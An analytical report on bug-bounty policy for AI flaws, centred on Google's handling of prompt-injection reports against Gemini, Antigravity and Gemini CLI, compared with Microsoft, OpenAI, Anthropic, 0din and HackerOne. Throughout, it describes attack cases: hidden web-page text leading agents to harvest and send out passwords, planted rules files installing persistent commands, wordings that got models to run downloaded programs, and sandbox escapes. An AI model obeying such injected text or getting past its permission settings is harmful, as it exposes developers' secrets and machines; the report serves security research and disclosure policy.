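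Rehberger's demonstration can fairly be called low impact, because a false memory that the user is 102 would confuse the user more than harm them. But memory exists to affect later sessions, so an attack on it shouldn't be judged by its impact on one session. Rehberger might have received a higher rating if he had planted something more harmful, such as a false phone number for the user's bank. Nassi and colleagues list permanent memory poisoning among five classes of threat to Gemini users, and they think people often underrate attacks of this sort.

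Google had known about the delaying technique for over a year, because Rehberger had also reported it. According to Techzine, Google had responded to an earlier data theft by restricting the links Gemini could display, and took no further steps once there was no known way to get the data out. The restriction stopped the leak but left the technique available for other purposes. SafeBreach's later attack on home appliances used a similar trick that relied on the user's "yes".

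Google has paid for other attacks on Gemini's memory, including two by Behi that earned $1,337 and $15,000. The $15,000 attack, which used a Jira task, was stronger than Rehberger's because the victim only had to ask about their own tasks and lost information they had really saved. Rehberger also reported his attack before the AI VRP introduced its context manipulation category. His attack might qualify now, unless the panel decided that uploading a document and replying required too much of the victim.

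### The Antigravity known-issues page

On 18 November 2025, Google released Antigravity, a code editor whose AI agents can edit files, run commands and use a web browser. It grew out of Windsurf, an editor whose code Google had licensed for about $2.4 billion. Rehberger had reported security flaws to Windsurf in May, and when he checked Antigravity, they were still there. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* describes five problems, including two ways to leak secrets from a developer's files and one way to run an attacker's program.

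By default, Antigravity let the model decide whether a command was safe to run without asking the user. The model often refused to download and run a program from the internet, but Rehberger found wordings that got both Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model that Antigravity also offered, to do it. He could also write the instructions in the invisible Unicode characters that FireTail had reported two months earlier. Google had dismissed FireTail's calendar attack as social engineering, but other products built on Gemini have the same weakness. In a code editor, it let a stranger run programs on the developer's computer.

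After researchers began reporting flaws like these, Google published a page of known issues for Antigravity and said its team was working on fixes. Reports of a known issue earn nothing. Mindgard's *Forced Descent* (2025), an account by an AI security company, quotes the two entries:

| Known issue | What the entry covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | The agent reads untrusted text and leaks the user's files | Attacks on Antigravity's browser agent |
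| Code execution | The agent reads untrusted text and runs commands, with automatic execution set to "Auto" or "Turbo" | Attacks on the browser agent, and attacks that work with automatic execution "Off" |

"Auto" lets the agent decide which commands to run without asking, and "Turbo" lets it run any command the user hasn't blocked. With "Off", it has to ask about every command the user hasn't approved in advance. Google explicitly invited reports of attacks that worked with "Off".

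### Reports at the edge of the list

On 19 November, the day after Antigravity launched, Mindgard reported that a malicious coding project could include a file of rules for Antigravity's agent. If a user opened the project, marked it as trusted and sent the agent any message, even "hi", the agent would change a settings file outside the project. The attacker's command then ran every time Antigravity started, even if the user had reinstalled it. The attack worked with automatic execution off.

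Google closed the report two days later as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)" and linked to the known-issues page. Mindgard objected, and Google reopened it the same day. Mindgard argued, among other things, that this wasn't prompt injection because Antigravity is designed to obey a project's rules. That argument is not very convincing, since the rules came from a stranger and made the agent do something the user never wanted. Mindgard's better argument was that automatic execution was off, so the report was of a kind Google invites on its known-issues page.

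On 25 November, Mindgard noticed that Google had widened the entry on data exfiltration. The old text mentioned only leaks through Markdown, a simple formatting language that the agent can use to display images. The new text added tool calls and "other means". Mindgard complained that Google had made the change without telling it. The change probably had little to do with Mindgard's finding, which concerned code execution, and may have reflected leaks that other people had reported. But researchers can't plan around a list that grows after they submit their work. It would be fairer to judge each report by the list in force the day it arrived.

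Mindgard published its findings that same day and described the flaw as "deliberately unmitigated by Google", which was premature because Google had reopened the report four days earlier. Later on 25 November, Google replied that it had filed a bug with the product team and that the flaw initially seemed "not severe enough" for a reward, although the panel would still consider it. Briefly's *Security researchers caution app developers about risks in using Google Antigravity* reports that Google was working to address the issue. Mindgard's account, last updated on 8 December, records no final decision on a reward.

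The known-issues page may also have kept Google from receiving a report. In PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, a developer gives the agent a web page with a software guide. Hidden text on the page makes the agent collect passwords from the developer's files and send them out through its browser. Antigravity had a list of sites the browser could visit, but the default list included one where anyone can create an address and read what is sent to it. The attack required the browser feature but otherwise worked with the default settings.

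PromptArmor, a security company, did not report its data-leak attack on Google Antigravity to Google because Google had indicated that it already knew about such leaks. By 25 November the attack was public, and Willison (2025) had shared it in *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*. However, the known-issues page, as Mindgard quotes it, did not apply to the browser agent, so PromptArmor might have had a claim to a reward. PromptArmor had also found three other ways to leak data that did not need the browser.

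Google did honor the exception for the "Off" setting in 2026. *Prompt Injection leads to RCE and Sandbox Escape in Antigravity* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes a flaw in the agent's file search, which passed its search text to another program without checking it. An attacker could use that text to make the program run a file. Antigravity treated the search as a built-in tool, not a command, so neither the "Off" setting nor Secure Mode, the strictest configuration, stopped it. Lisichkin, of Pillar Security, reported the flaw on 7 January. Google accepted the report on 24 January, fixed the flaw by 28 February and awarded a bounty on 26 March. CyberScoop's *Vuln in Google's Antigravity AI agent manager could escape sandbox* (2026) also reported the fix and the payment.

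Lisichkin's first demonstration was a direct injection, typed into the agent's own chat. Google accepted the report anyway, presumably because the flaw was in a control that was supposed to work no matter what the model was told.

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports that Google considered two later Antigravity findings valid but downgraded them because they were difficult to exploit. In one, the agent wrote a file inside the project that the editor later ran automatically, outside the agent's restrictions. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* says that Google "downgraded its two and moved on" without patching them. Under Google's general rules, a downgrade only lowers the reward, so the researchers may well have been paid, but neither source gives an amount.

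### Firebase Studio and Gemini CLI

Two cases from other developer tools are useful comparisons because Google could trace the harm to specific mistakes. In the first, Google paid $7,500 for a flaw in Firebase Studio, a browser-based coding environment. ndevtk (2026) explains in *XSS in Firebase Studio (Awarded $7500, Deprecated)* that one page inside the environment would run code contained in its own URL. An attacker who knew the ID of a victim's project could send the victim to that URL and run code in the environment. This was ordinary cross-site scripting and didn't require a model to follow injected instructions, so the payment sets no precedent for prompt injection, even though Firebase Studio is a tool for building software with AI.

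The second case did begin with an injection. Google used its Gemini CLI agent to sort the bug reports that anyone can post on the project's public GitHub page. In *A WIF Of Fresh Access*, published in August 2026, Lisichkin describes how a malicious bug report could give an attacker control of a Google Cloud project. The injection made the agent run a command that sent out a file of temporary login details. An attacker could use these to log in as the account that did the sorting, which had permission to act as any other account in the project, including one that could edit almost everything.

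Google had already fixed a closely related flaw. *My Agentic Trust Issues* (Lisichkin, 2026) gives its severity as 10, the maximum on the standard scale. Google's advisory, reproduced in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-37208* (2026), credits Lisichkin and Elad Meged of Novee Security with reporting it through the VRP. The fix used a renamed setting to limit which commands the agent could run. Google's own workflow still used the old name, so Gemini CLI ignored the setting and allowed every command.

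Lisichkin first tried to make Gemini repeat the login details in its public log, which was a simpler attack. Gemini printed about 900 characters of a code more than 3,000 characters long. Lisichkin expected Google to treat this as a minor leak and kept looking. The final demonstration ran in a copy of Google's workflow, with the agent's instructions relaxed so it would reliably attempt the command. It therefore showed that the settings were unsafe, but not how often the real agent would have obeyed.

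Google accepted the report on 11 June 2026, the day it arrived, and had made the main fixes by 17 June. It later explained that the cloud project was a sandbox used only for sorting these bug reports. But the excessive permission came from a setup script that Google also offered to its customers, who might have connected the agent to something more valuable, so the sandbox would not have been a good reason for a low rating. Google narrowed the permission in the script as well. Lisichkin thanks Google for the quick response and doesn't mention a bounty. The October pause in the open-source program can't explain the omission, because the report arrived before the pause.

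### Duplicates and consent

Google's practical reason for refusing known issues is that repeated reports take staff time and teach it nothing. In Antigravity's first week, Rehberger and a researcher called p1njc70r both reported that the agent could leak data through images. If Google had paid each of them $15,000, the AI VRP's highest base reward for data theft, it would have spent $30,000 on one bug. ndevtk also describes what appears to be the same self-running project file that Pillar Security reported. When Google raised its standard of proof for some open-source reports, it said it wanted its triage teams to "focus on the most critical threats", as quoted in Briefly's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google*.

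A public list of known issues can also save researchers time. HiddenLayer reported its Google Slides attack and only then learned that Google already knew about it. With a list, HiddenLayer could have checked before reporting the attack.

These are good reasons to refuse an exact repeat, but much weaker reasons to refuse every report that fits the description "data exfiltration through prompt injection". An image, a tool that fetches web pages and a badly chosen list of approved sites are separate routes for exfiltrating data, and Google can close each one without touching the others. Embrace The Red calls the repairs "relatively simple bug fixes". A report of a fourth route would give Google new information, even though the model's underlying weakness is the same. A broad entry in the list of known issues could lead Google to reject such a report. The Gemini CLI report, for example, looked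 like a repeat of a flaw Google had fixed, and a busy triager might have closed it if the list had included "code execution through prompt injection".

Google also argues that the user accepted the tool's powers. It implies this on its known-issues page, where it invites reports only when automatic execution is off. A coding agent that can't run commands is much less useful, and opening a stranger's code was risky long before agents existed. Google says in its abuse rules that it often shouldn't disable a feature just because someone can misuse it. On this view, a developer who lets an agent run commands without asking has made a reasonable tradeoff, and the risk that it might run a harmful command is part of that tradeoff rather than a bug.

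The strength of this argument depends on what users agreed to. At launch, "Auto" was the default, and many people probably never changed it. The agent, which is the main reason to install Antigravity, also didn't work in a project unless the user had marked it as trusted. Mindgard points out that in Visual Studio Code, the Microsoft editor on which Antigravity is based, people can decline to trust a project and still use most features. PromptArmor adds that Antigravity encourages people to run several agents in the background, so they are unlikely to be watching when one of them goes wrong.

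More importantly, a developer who agrees to give an agent a power has not agreed that it may ignore the limits on that power. In PromptArmor's case, the agent read a password file that a setting was supposed to block. In Mindgard's, it changed a file outside the project, although a setting prohibited that. A developer who had read every warning and left both protections on would still have been exposed. The consent argument therefore doesn't apply to such cases, and Google was right to reopen Mindgard's report.

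The strongest objection to a known-issues list is that it ends rewards for reporting flaws that attackers can still exploit just as easily. Until Google fixes a listed flaw, researchers also have less reason to report new variants. PromptArmor's decision not to report is a small example. Google may already have known about all four leaks, but it had no chance to check before the first one became public.

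Google also sometimes pays for reports about risks it has accepted rather than fixed. It paid ndevtk $500 for a trick that disguised the recipient's address in Gmail's Android app, so that a message to an unrelated domain appeared to be going to google.com. ndevtk marks the report "WAI", short for working as intended. Google could likewise pay for reports of new ways to cause a known kind of leak, perhaps at a reduced rate.

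### A fix date, a safe default and a clear warning

A deadline for fixes would best answer the objection. Google said its team was working on the Antigravity flaws, but the entries Mindgard quotes give no deadline. Google could let each entry expire after 90 days, the time it requested to deal with the calendar attacks, and then resume paying for reports of that flaw. It would pay nothing extra if it fixed the flaw in time. A deadline makes more sense for a flaw that engineers can fix, such as the image leak, than for the model's general tendency to obey text in files, which nobody knows how to remove.

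For that kind of risk, the default setting matters more. Google seems to have improved Antigravity's default since the launch, because Lisichkin (2026) says in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 1* that Secure Mode was on by default. One of the two attacks that Google downgraded worked only if the user turned Secure Mode off and let the agent run every command without asking. A lower reward seems reasonable there because the user chose that setting, although Lisichkin objects, surely correctly, that people choose it when they get tired of clicking "approve". The other attack, with the self-running file, got past Secure Mode. Google may be right that it is difficult to exploit, but it can't say that those users accepted the risk. A safer default was also available, since ndevtk notes that Visual Studio Code's own agent asks before it edits such files.

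The same principle applies to Gemini's memory. Embrace The Red recommends that Gemini ask the user before saving anything, whereas the existing notice appears when the memory tool is already running. Asking would interrupt people more often, but a specific request would be harder to miss than a small notice.

Google warned Antigravity's users about data leaks when they first opened the program, and about "data exfiltration or data loss" when they marked a project as trusted. Neither warning prepared them for a project that could install a command on their computer and keep running it after they had reinstalled the editor. The known-issues page was more specific about commands, but Google put it on a site for bug hunters, where most developers would never see it. A clear warning would appear in the product, describe the worst likely outcome and name the setting that prevents it. Mindgard could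 not find a setting that stopped its attack, so until Google fixed the flaw, the only honest advice would have been not to open strangers' projects in Antigravity.

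## How other AI companies judge the same findings

Google pays for the effects of a prompt injection but not for the injection itself, and most large AI companies with published rules do something similar. The companies differ more over how much the victim's actions matter, how reliably an attack has to work, and how much to pay.

### A survey of 264 companies

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) takes its title from a sentence in Google's abuse rules. Piao, Li and Woods looked for the vulnerability disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products, which they found through lists from the research company Gartner. They found no public way to report a flaw to 96 of the companies (36 percent). About 40 percent offered rewards, and only 48 companies (18 percent) mentioned AI risks in their policies.

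The researchers then counted how often those 48 policies accepted or excluded each kind of flaw. These are some of the results:

| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Getting around authorization | 8 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

On this evidence, Google's position is ordinary. But the figures for prompt injection come from only 14 mentions across the 264 companies, and those for jailbreaks from 11. If two of the ten policies that accept prompt injections stopped accepting them, the share in scope would fall from 71 percent to 57 percent. The rows also overlap, since a company that pays for leaks of customer data may never use the words "prompt injection".

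A policy that doesn't mention AI can still cover it. Cursor, a code editor, has no AI rules in its policy but has fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run code. The survey ended in August 2025, before Google launched the AI VRP, so it describes Google's older rules.

Eight companies said they excluded certain reports because they showed too little impact, seven because the model was behaving as expected, and five because the results could not be reproduced consistently. Google's stock phrase "intended behavior" expresses the second of these reasons. Google said it excluded jailbreaks partly because fully preventing them "may be completely infeasible".

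Only 33 programs published what they paid for AI flaws. Of these, 20 paid the same rates as for other flaws, nine paid more than for most comparable flaws, and four paid less. None paid more for an AI flaw than for the most serious traditional one.

### Mechanism and security goal

Piao and colleagues contrast defining a flaw by its mechanism, such as prompt injection or data poisoning, with defining it by the security goal that the attack defeats, such as keeping one customer's data away from another. Under the second kind of rule, a leak counts as a flaw whether the attacker used SQL injection or prompt injection. Companies accepted 91 percent of the flaws they defined by security goal.

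The AI VRP mostly uses the second approach. Its categories for data theft and rogue actions describe the harm to the victim, and an injection is only one way to cause it. Phishing enablement is a mixture because it requires HTML. Google's known-issues page for Antigravity, by contrast, excludes a leak partly because it happened through the agent reading untrusted text. Two developers could therefore lose the same password file in different ways, and only one of their reports would qualify for a reward.

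A company that defines flaws by the security goals they violate can judge a prompt injection report without deciding whether the model malfunctioned. For example, it can call it a flaw if a stranger's email made Gemini send out the victim's files. The disadvantage is that traditional security goals protect data and systems, and a false statement by the model may not damage either.

Piao and colleagues compare AI companies to the makers of spell-checkers, whom nobody expects to stop their products from correcting the grammar of abusive or false text. The comparison works well for a jailbreak, where the user gets the text they asked for, but poorly for the fake password warnings that HiddenLayer and 0din demonstrated. In those cases, a stranger chose the words and the user thought they came from the assistant.

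### Microsoft

Microsoft seems to have been somewhat closer to the researchers' position at first. *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, which introduced Microsoft's severity ratings for AI flaws in 2023, explained that the ability to inject a prompt "is not in itself a vulnerability" but became one if the injected text substantially changed what the model did. Microsoft gave a higher rating if other users saw the manipulated response, which seems to cover a fake warning in someone's email summary.

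By November 2024, Microsoft had a stricter scale for prompt injection:

- **Critical:** the attacker steals another user's data or performs privileged actions as that user, with no action by the victim.
- **Important:** the same, but the victim has to do something, such as click.
- **Content-related issue:** the attacker only influences what the model says.

Microsoft has since revised the scale, but the 2026 rules of its *Copilot Bounty Program* still exclude content-related issues. They also exclude injections that have no security impact on anyone but the attacker, and attempts to extract the system prompt. A researcher who reported a fake password warning would therefore probably get the same answer from Microsoft as from Google.

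The two companies' rewards differ more. Microsoft pays $250 to $30,000 for Copilot reports, but the maximum for "inference manipulation", the category that covers prompt injection, is $8,000. The maximum is $12,000 for information disclosure and $30,000 for code injection. If a report fits several categories, Microsoft pays the highest award. It therefore makes sense for a researcher whose injection leaks private messages to present it as a leak, in reports to Google as well.

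Microsoft also reduces rewards more than Google does when an attack requires user interaction. Moving from Critical to Important halves Microsoft's maximum reward for both inference manipulation and information disclosure, while a downgrade under Google's general rules typically reduces the reward by about a quarter. It isn't clear how Microsoft would rate an attack that only requires the victim to ask about today's meetings, since that is an interaction, but an ordinary one.

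Microsoft also asks researchers to type a short command that displays the conversation's ID and to include that ID in their report. Google argues that jailbreaks belong in its feedback tool because of the details the tool records, and Microsoft's approach weakens that argument.

Google's rules are more favorable to researchers in other respects. Microsoft may refuse reports about any pattern for which it is "actively investigating broad mitigations", but its program rules don't identify those patterns. Google's known-issues page at least listed the issues it covered.

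The Copilot program also applies only to personal accounts. The closest equivalent to Gemini in Workspace is Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside Outlook, Word, Teams and OneDrive. Microsoft ran a dedicated bounty for it from 17 February to 18 March 2026, open only to participants in a hacking event. Flaws found at other times may still qualify for a standard award. Google covers its core Workspace applications all year.

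### OpenAI

OpenAI used to exclude flaws in its models from its bounty program because, it told researchers, they "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". In March 2026 it partly reversed this policy by opening a second program for safety and abuse problems. OpenAI (2026) accepts injections in which a third party's text reliably hijacks a victim's agent and makes it leak sensitive information or do something harmful. This is close to Google's two top categories, but OpenAI also requires the attack to work at least half the time.

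Ordinary jailbreaks are out of scope, although OpenAI sometimes runs private campaigns on particular dangers, such as biological weapons. Unlike Google's published categories, OpenAI's program also allows case-by-case rewards for other flaws if they offer a direct path to user harm and there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps". FireTail's invisible characters would be a good candidate because a filter could remove them, although ChatGPT appeared to do so already. White text in an email would be a weaker one because an attacker can easily hide text another way.

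The payment may depend on which of OpenAI's two programs takes the report. The safety program pays up to $7,500 for serious, consistently reproducible problems, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. The security program now pays up to $30,000 for critical flaws in core products and up to $100,000, before bonuses, for exceptional ones, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). OpenAI's staff can move a report from one program to the other, so a researcher who uses an injection to steal a ChatGPT user's data could earn more if the report goes to the security program.

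### Anthropic

Anthropic's public bounty rules of May 2026 don't mention prompt injection. The program covers flaws in the company's infrastructure and code, and reports must include steps that reproduce the problem. Jailbreaks, harmful content, hallucinations and social engineering are out of scope, though Anthropic accepts jailbreak reports by email. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* also announced an invitation-only program to test the company's defenses.

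Some of Anthropic's rules for Claude Code, its coding agent, resemble Google's position on Antigravity. Anthropic was working on a broad fix for attacks that bypass the agent's permission prompts for running commands. It welcomed reports of such attacks but warned that it would probably close them as duplicates. If a user lets Claude Code edit files without asking, and other software then runs one of those files, Anthropic considers that the user's responsibility. Google accepted a similar finding in Antigravity, though that attack also bypassed the editor's strictest setting.

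Anthropic also pays only once for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. For web bugs, this is a sensible way to stop people from splitting one mistake into several reports. But prompt injections all share one root cause, so if Anthropic applied the rule strictly, it might pay only once for all of them. Presumably it would look for a more specific cause, such as a tool with too much access.

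### 0din and HackerOne

In March 2026, Mozilla's 0din program began accepting attacks on AI agents, including Google's. Eddings (2026), in *0DIN Expands*, explains that 0din first asks whether the attacker could read private data, change it or run code. It then rates the damage, the number of products affected and the way the attack reaches the victim:

| Attack | What the victim does | Severity |
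|---|---|---|
| Zero-click | Nothing | High |
| Passive trigger | Something routine, such as opening a file | Medium |
| Active deception | Something the attacker has to talk them into | Low |

An attack that requires the victim to paste the attacker's prompt into their own agent earns nothing.

This scale handles user interaction better than Microsoft's because it separates what people do anyway from what an attacker has to persuade them to do. Most of the calendar attacks on Gemini would probably count as passive triggers. But the agent rules also require private data to be involved, so the fake warning in Gmail summaries that 0din publicized in 2025 would not meet them.

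0din does pay for jailbreaks. A method now has to work on at least two kinds of forbidden content, such as drug recipes and weapons. Eddings argues that a trick limited to one subject usually exploits a narrow gap in a model's training. 0din scores jailbreaks with the formula

score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3R + 0.3F)

where V is the share of companies affected, M the share of models, R how well the method adapts to other subjects, and F the quality of the forbidden output. Suppose a jailbreak produces perfect output (F = 1) and adapts moderately well (R = 0.5). If it works on one company in five and one model in ten, it scores 5.15. If it works on every model from every company, it scores 8.5.

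The rule about two subjects makes it somewhat easier to decide what counts as a new jailbreak, because it filters out many small variations. 0din can also reward a weakness that many companies share, whereas a company running its own program has reason to consider only its own products.

HackerOne, which hosts bounty programs for other companies, is more sympathetic to findings that only mislead people. A sample severity table in its *AI Security Bounty Engagement Best Practices* gives the top rating, worth $7,000, to an attack that tampers with an assistant's sources "so that every user sees malicious or misleading content", even if no data leaks. The table is advice rather than any company's policy, and the example affects all of an assistant's users at once. But it suggests that a bounty program can treat a false answer as a security problem if enough people see it.

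### Four findings under five sets of rules

The table below applies these rules to four hypothetical findings. The dollar amounts are maximums before bonuses for a well-written report, and the Microsoft column is for the personal version of Copilot. The Google amount in the second row covers no downgrade or one downgrade.

| Finding | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Anthropic | 0din |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
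| An injection leaks private messages with no action by the victim | $15,000 | $12,000 | $7,500 in the safety program | Not specified | In scope, high for delivery |
| The same leak, but the victim must click a link | $11,250 to $15,000 | $6,000 | $7,500 in the safety program | Not specified | In scope, medium or low for delivery |
| An injection puts a fake password warning in a summary | Probably nothing | Nothing | Case by case | Probably nothing | Fits no agent category |
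| A jailbreak works in the user's own session | Nothing | Nothing | Private campaigns only | Invitation-only program | In scope if it works on two subjects |

Google's written rules are comparatively generous for data theft, at least in its main products. They are about average for the fake warning, and the researchers' complaint about that applies to the whole industry. However, written maximums are a poor guide to actual payments.

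### One technique, three payments

In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack called "Comment and Control", which he had reported to three companies. It worked against coding agents that run on GitHub, a site where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. An attacker writes instructions in a comment or a title there. The agent reads them as part of its job and reveals secret keys belonging to the project. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* gives the payments:

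| Agent | What the victim must do | The company's assessment | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | Nothing | Critical | $100 |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | Nothing | Confirmed | $1,337 |
| GitHub's Copilot Agent | Assign the attacker's issue to Copilot | Known architectural limitation | $500 |

Anthropic gave the report the highest severity but paid the least. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that Anthropic asked Guan whether the attack could also steal GitHub access tokens. After learning that it could, Anthropic raised the severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10, then paid $100.

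ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft Claude Code Gemini Cli* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Anthropic's May 2026 rules set a $100 reward for reports that lead it to add a security warning to its documentation, which this one did. They also rank most flaws in GitHub Actions, the system these agents run on, below flaws in core products. The rules may well explain the amount, although this version dates from six months after the payment. The payment seems to have depended on whether Anthropic had ever promised to prevent the attack, rather than on the severity score, which measured how much damage the attack could do.

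GitHub, which Microsoft owns but which runs its own bounty program, at first closed the report, telling Guan that this was a known issue without significant risk and that its staff couldn't reproduce it. Guan replied with a piece of Copilot's own code meant to hide such keys from the agent's commands. GitHub reopened the report and paid $500, but still described the problem as one it had already identified. Mindgard's best argument to Google about Antigravity was similarly that the attack got past a protection Google itself had provided. This is a much stronger reply to "known issue" than insisting that the attack is dangerous.

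Google paid the most, $1,337, but that is less than a tenth of the AI VRP's maximum for data theft. Google has not explained the figure, which matches three ratings on the old grid of impact and probability, including high impact with low probability. A low probability would be hard to justify for an attack that starts automatically when a stranger posts a comment.

### Why the payments are hard to compare

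The three agents had different jobs and different defenses, so these payments don't show that Google values prompt injection reports 13 times as much as Anthropic. Copilot had three extra layers of protection, which Guan had to defeat one by one, and that might justify a higher reward. It also needed a person to assign the issue, which might justify a lower one. The payments were also months apart, with Anthropic's in November 2025 and GitHub's in March 2026. *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026) reports that GitHub has since split its program into a public and a private one. Its $500 payment may therefore be a poor guide to what it would pay now.

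The payments show that all three companies will reward a researcher for stealing keys through an injection, even when they consider the underlying weakness unfixable or already known. A reward doesn't mean the company has fixed the problem thoroughly. Guan told SecurityWeek that Google had added warnings to the agent's instructions but left it with the same tools. Anthropic had blocked only the command used in the demonstration, and Guan thought a modified attack would still work.

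A later set of findings removes one of these difficulties, because the companies could not blame the flaws on a customer's unusual configuration. At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, the security company Novee presented flaws in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Novee found them in the companies' own code repositories, where the agents ran with default settings.

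A better experiment for the dispute over false answers would be to report the same fake password warning to Google, Microsoft and OpenAI in the same week. FireTail tried its invisible text on several assistants, but that compared the products rather than the companies' decisions. Google and Microsoft would probably refuse the report. OpenAI's decision is harder to predict because its rules could cover a flaw that hurts users and has a specific fix.

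## How payout rules affect what is found and published

A researcher who disagrees with Google's decision on a prompt injection report can send more proof, argue that the decision was wrong, extend the attack to do more harm, take the finding to another buyer, or publish it. Because Google's rules make some of these choices pay much better than others, they influence which injections researchers look for and which ones people outside Google hear about.

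### Options after a refusal or a low reward

Replying to the original report with more proof or a better argument takes the least effort, and it sometimes works. Google reopened Mindgard's report about Antigravity on the day Mindgard objected, and GitHub reopened Guan's after he pointed out that his attack defeated a protection. But researchers cannot appeal to anyone outside Google, because Google says the decision to pay is "entirely at our discretion".

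Google may accept a report and still refuse to pay for it. *Google told researcher 'Nice catch!' Then denied bug bounty for flaw* (Lyons, 2026) describes a report that Justin O'Leary sent Google on 8 March 2026 about Config Connector, a tool for managing Google Cloud resources. O'Leary said the tool could let an attacker take over a company's entire cloud organization. On 27 March, a Google engineer accepted the report, wrote "Nice catch!" and filed a bug with the product team. Eleven days later, Google notified O'Leary by automated message that the software was working as intended and that the panel would pay nothing.

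Google told Lyons that the attack works only from an account that the customer has already given administrator powers over the organization. That may be a good reason to refuse, but in June the report was still marked as accepted and top priority. Google warns researchers that it uses priority only to sort incoming reports, and that the panel may pay well for a low-priority report and little for a high-priority one. O'Leary's finding was a conventional cloud flaw, but prompt injection reports go through the same two stages.

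Selling a finding elsewhere is hard. Google says that reports made through a vulnerability broker typically don't qualify for a reward, because it objects to people sharing a flaw privately for any purpose except fixing it. A researcher who wants to keep both options would therefore do better to report to Google first. Mozilla's 0din program might buy some jailbreaks, but it is a poor market for the fake warnings that Google and researchers disagree about most often.

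After a refusal, publishing costs the researcher no reward.

### Disclosure terms and safe harbor

A researcher who publishes while a report is still open can lose the payment. Google promises to fix bugs in a sensible time and asks for reasonable advance notice in exchange, but its bounty rules don't say how long is reasonable. Google does set time limits for flaws it finds in other companies' products. It publishes the details after 90 days, or sooner if the company releases a fix. It will wait up to 14 days longer for a scheduled fix, and it supports publication after seven days if attackers are already using an unpatched flaw. Google says it "expects to be held to the same standard", so a researcher who had waited 90 days would have a good argument if Google withheld a reward because they published too early.

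Google has sometimes met that standard with Gemini. It confirmed that it had stopped SafeBreach's notification attack 89 days after SafeBreach reported it. GeminiJack, the flaw in Gemini Enterprise, took about five months.

Researchers are freer to publish a refused report under Google's general rules than on some bounty platforms. *The Disclosure Gap* (2026), a critical blog post about those platforms, quotes HackerOne guidance that researchers may not write up a report labeled "Informative" or "N/A" without checking with the program first. To join a private program there, they must also agree never to disclose the bugs they submit to it. Google's general rules contain no such ban, and HiddenLayer and FireTail both published findings that Google had refused.

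Those rules, however, offer researchers less legal protection than the "safe harbor" many companies provide, which is a promise not to take legal action over good-faith testing. The fullest versions authorize the testing under anti-hacking laws and exempt it from anti-circumvention laws and the product's terms of service. HackerOne provides one standard statement for traditional security research and another for research on AI systems. The February 2025 version of Google's general rules has no equivalent, only a requirement that testing "must not violate any law". Google did announce a Security Research Legal Defense Fund in *Escaping the Doom Loop*, though.

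A safe harbor from Google wouldn't fully cover research on indirect injections, because these attacks can pass through other companies' services. Behi delivered one through Jira, and SafeBreach used messages from WhatsApp and Slack. Google can't authorize testing of those services, so researchers who use them also have to check each company's rules.

### What Google's AI totals count

The published totals for AI rewards are hard to reconcile because they cover different periods and news reports differ on what some of the totals include.

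| Amount | What it appears to count | Source |
|---|---|---|
| More than $430,000 | Rewards for flaws in AI products up to the AI VRP's launch in October 2025 | SecurityWeek |
| More than $400,000 | The AI bugSWAT in Tokyo, April 2025 | Google |
| $350,000 or $390,000 | The AI VRP from its launch to the end of 2025 | TechRadar gives the lower figure, heise online the higher |
| $890,000 | All AI flaws in 2025 | heise online |

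SecurityWeek instead credits the whole $890,000 to the AI VRP. That is probably a mistake or a looser use of the name, since the program existed for less than three months of the year.

The $430,000 paid before the launch and the $350,000 paid after it add up to $780,000, which is $110,000 less than the 2025 total. The higher figure for the AI VRP reduces the gap to $70,000. The real gap may be larger, because some of the $430,000 was paid before 2025.

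The figures are consistent if the $430,000 excludes the Tokyo event. The $890,000 would then consist of $350,000 from the AI VRP, $400,000 from Tokyo and about $140,000 for other AI reports between January and early October. Carta's earlier winnings give this reading some support. If the $430,000 included Tokyo, only about $30,000 would be left for everything else, which is less than the $50,000 the team earned in 2023. But part of the team's money was for conventional flaws, and the 2023 event ended just before Google formally added AI to its bounty rules. Rewards for AI flaws in Chrome or Android could also explain some of the gap.

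If this reading is right, Google's payments for AI reports outside Tokyo rose from about $15,000 a month to more than $120,000 a month once the AI VRP began. The program's clearer rules and higher rewards may have attracted more or better work. But Google also held an event in Mexico City that October with AI among its targets, and it may have been paying for a backlog of older reports.

AI rewards grew in 2025. Google (2025) reported paying just over $290,000 in 2024 through its entire Abuse VRP, which then also handled AI reports. In 2025, it paid three times that for AI reports alone, but this was still only about 5 percent of the $17.1 million it paid across all its programs.

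### Rewards per report at live events

Google has published the number of reports and the total rewards for each of its four bugSWAT events in 2025. Dividing the total rewards by the number of reports gives the average reward per report for each event.

| Event | Reports | Rewards | Average per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo, AI | More than 70 | More than $400,000 | About $5,700 |
| Sunnyvale, cloud | 130 | $1,600,000 | About $12,300 |
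| Las Vegas | 77 | $380,000 | About $4,900 |
| Mexico City, mixed targets | 107 | $566,000 so far | About $5,300 |

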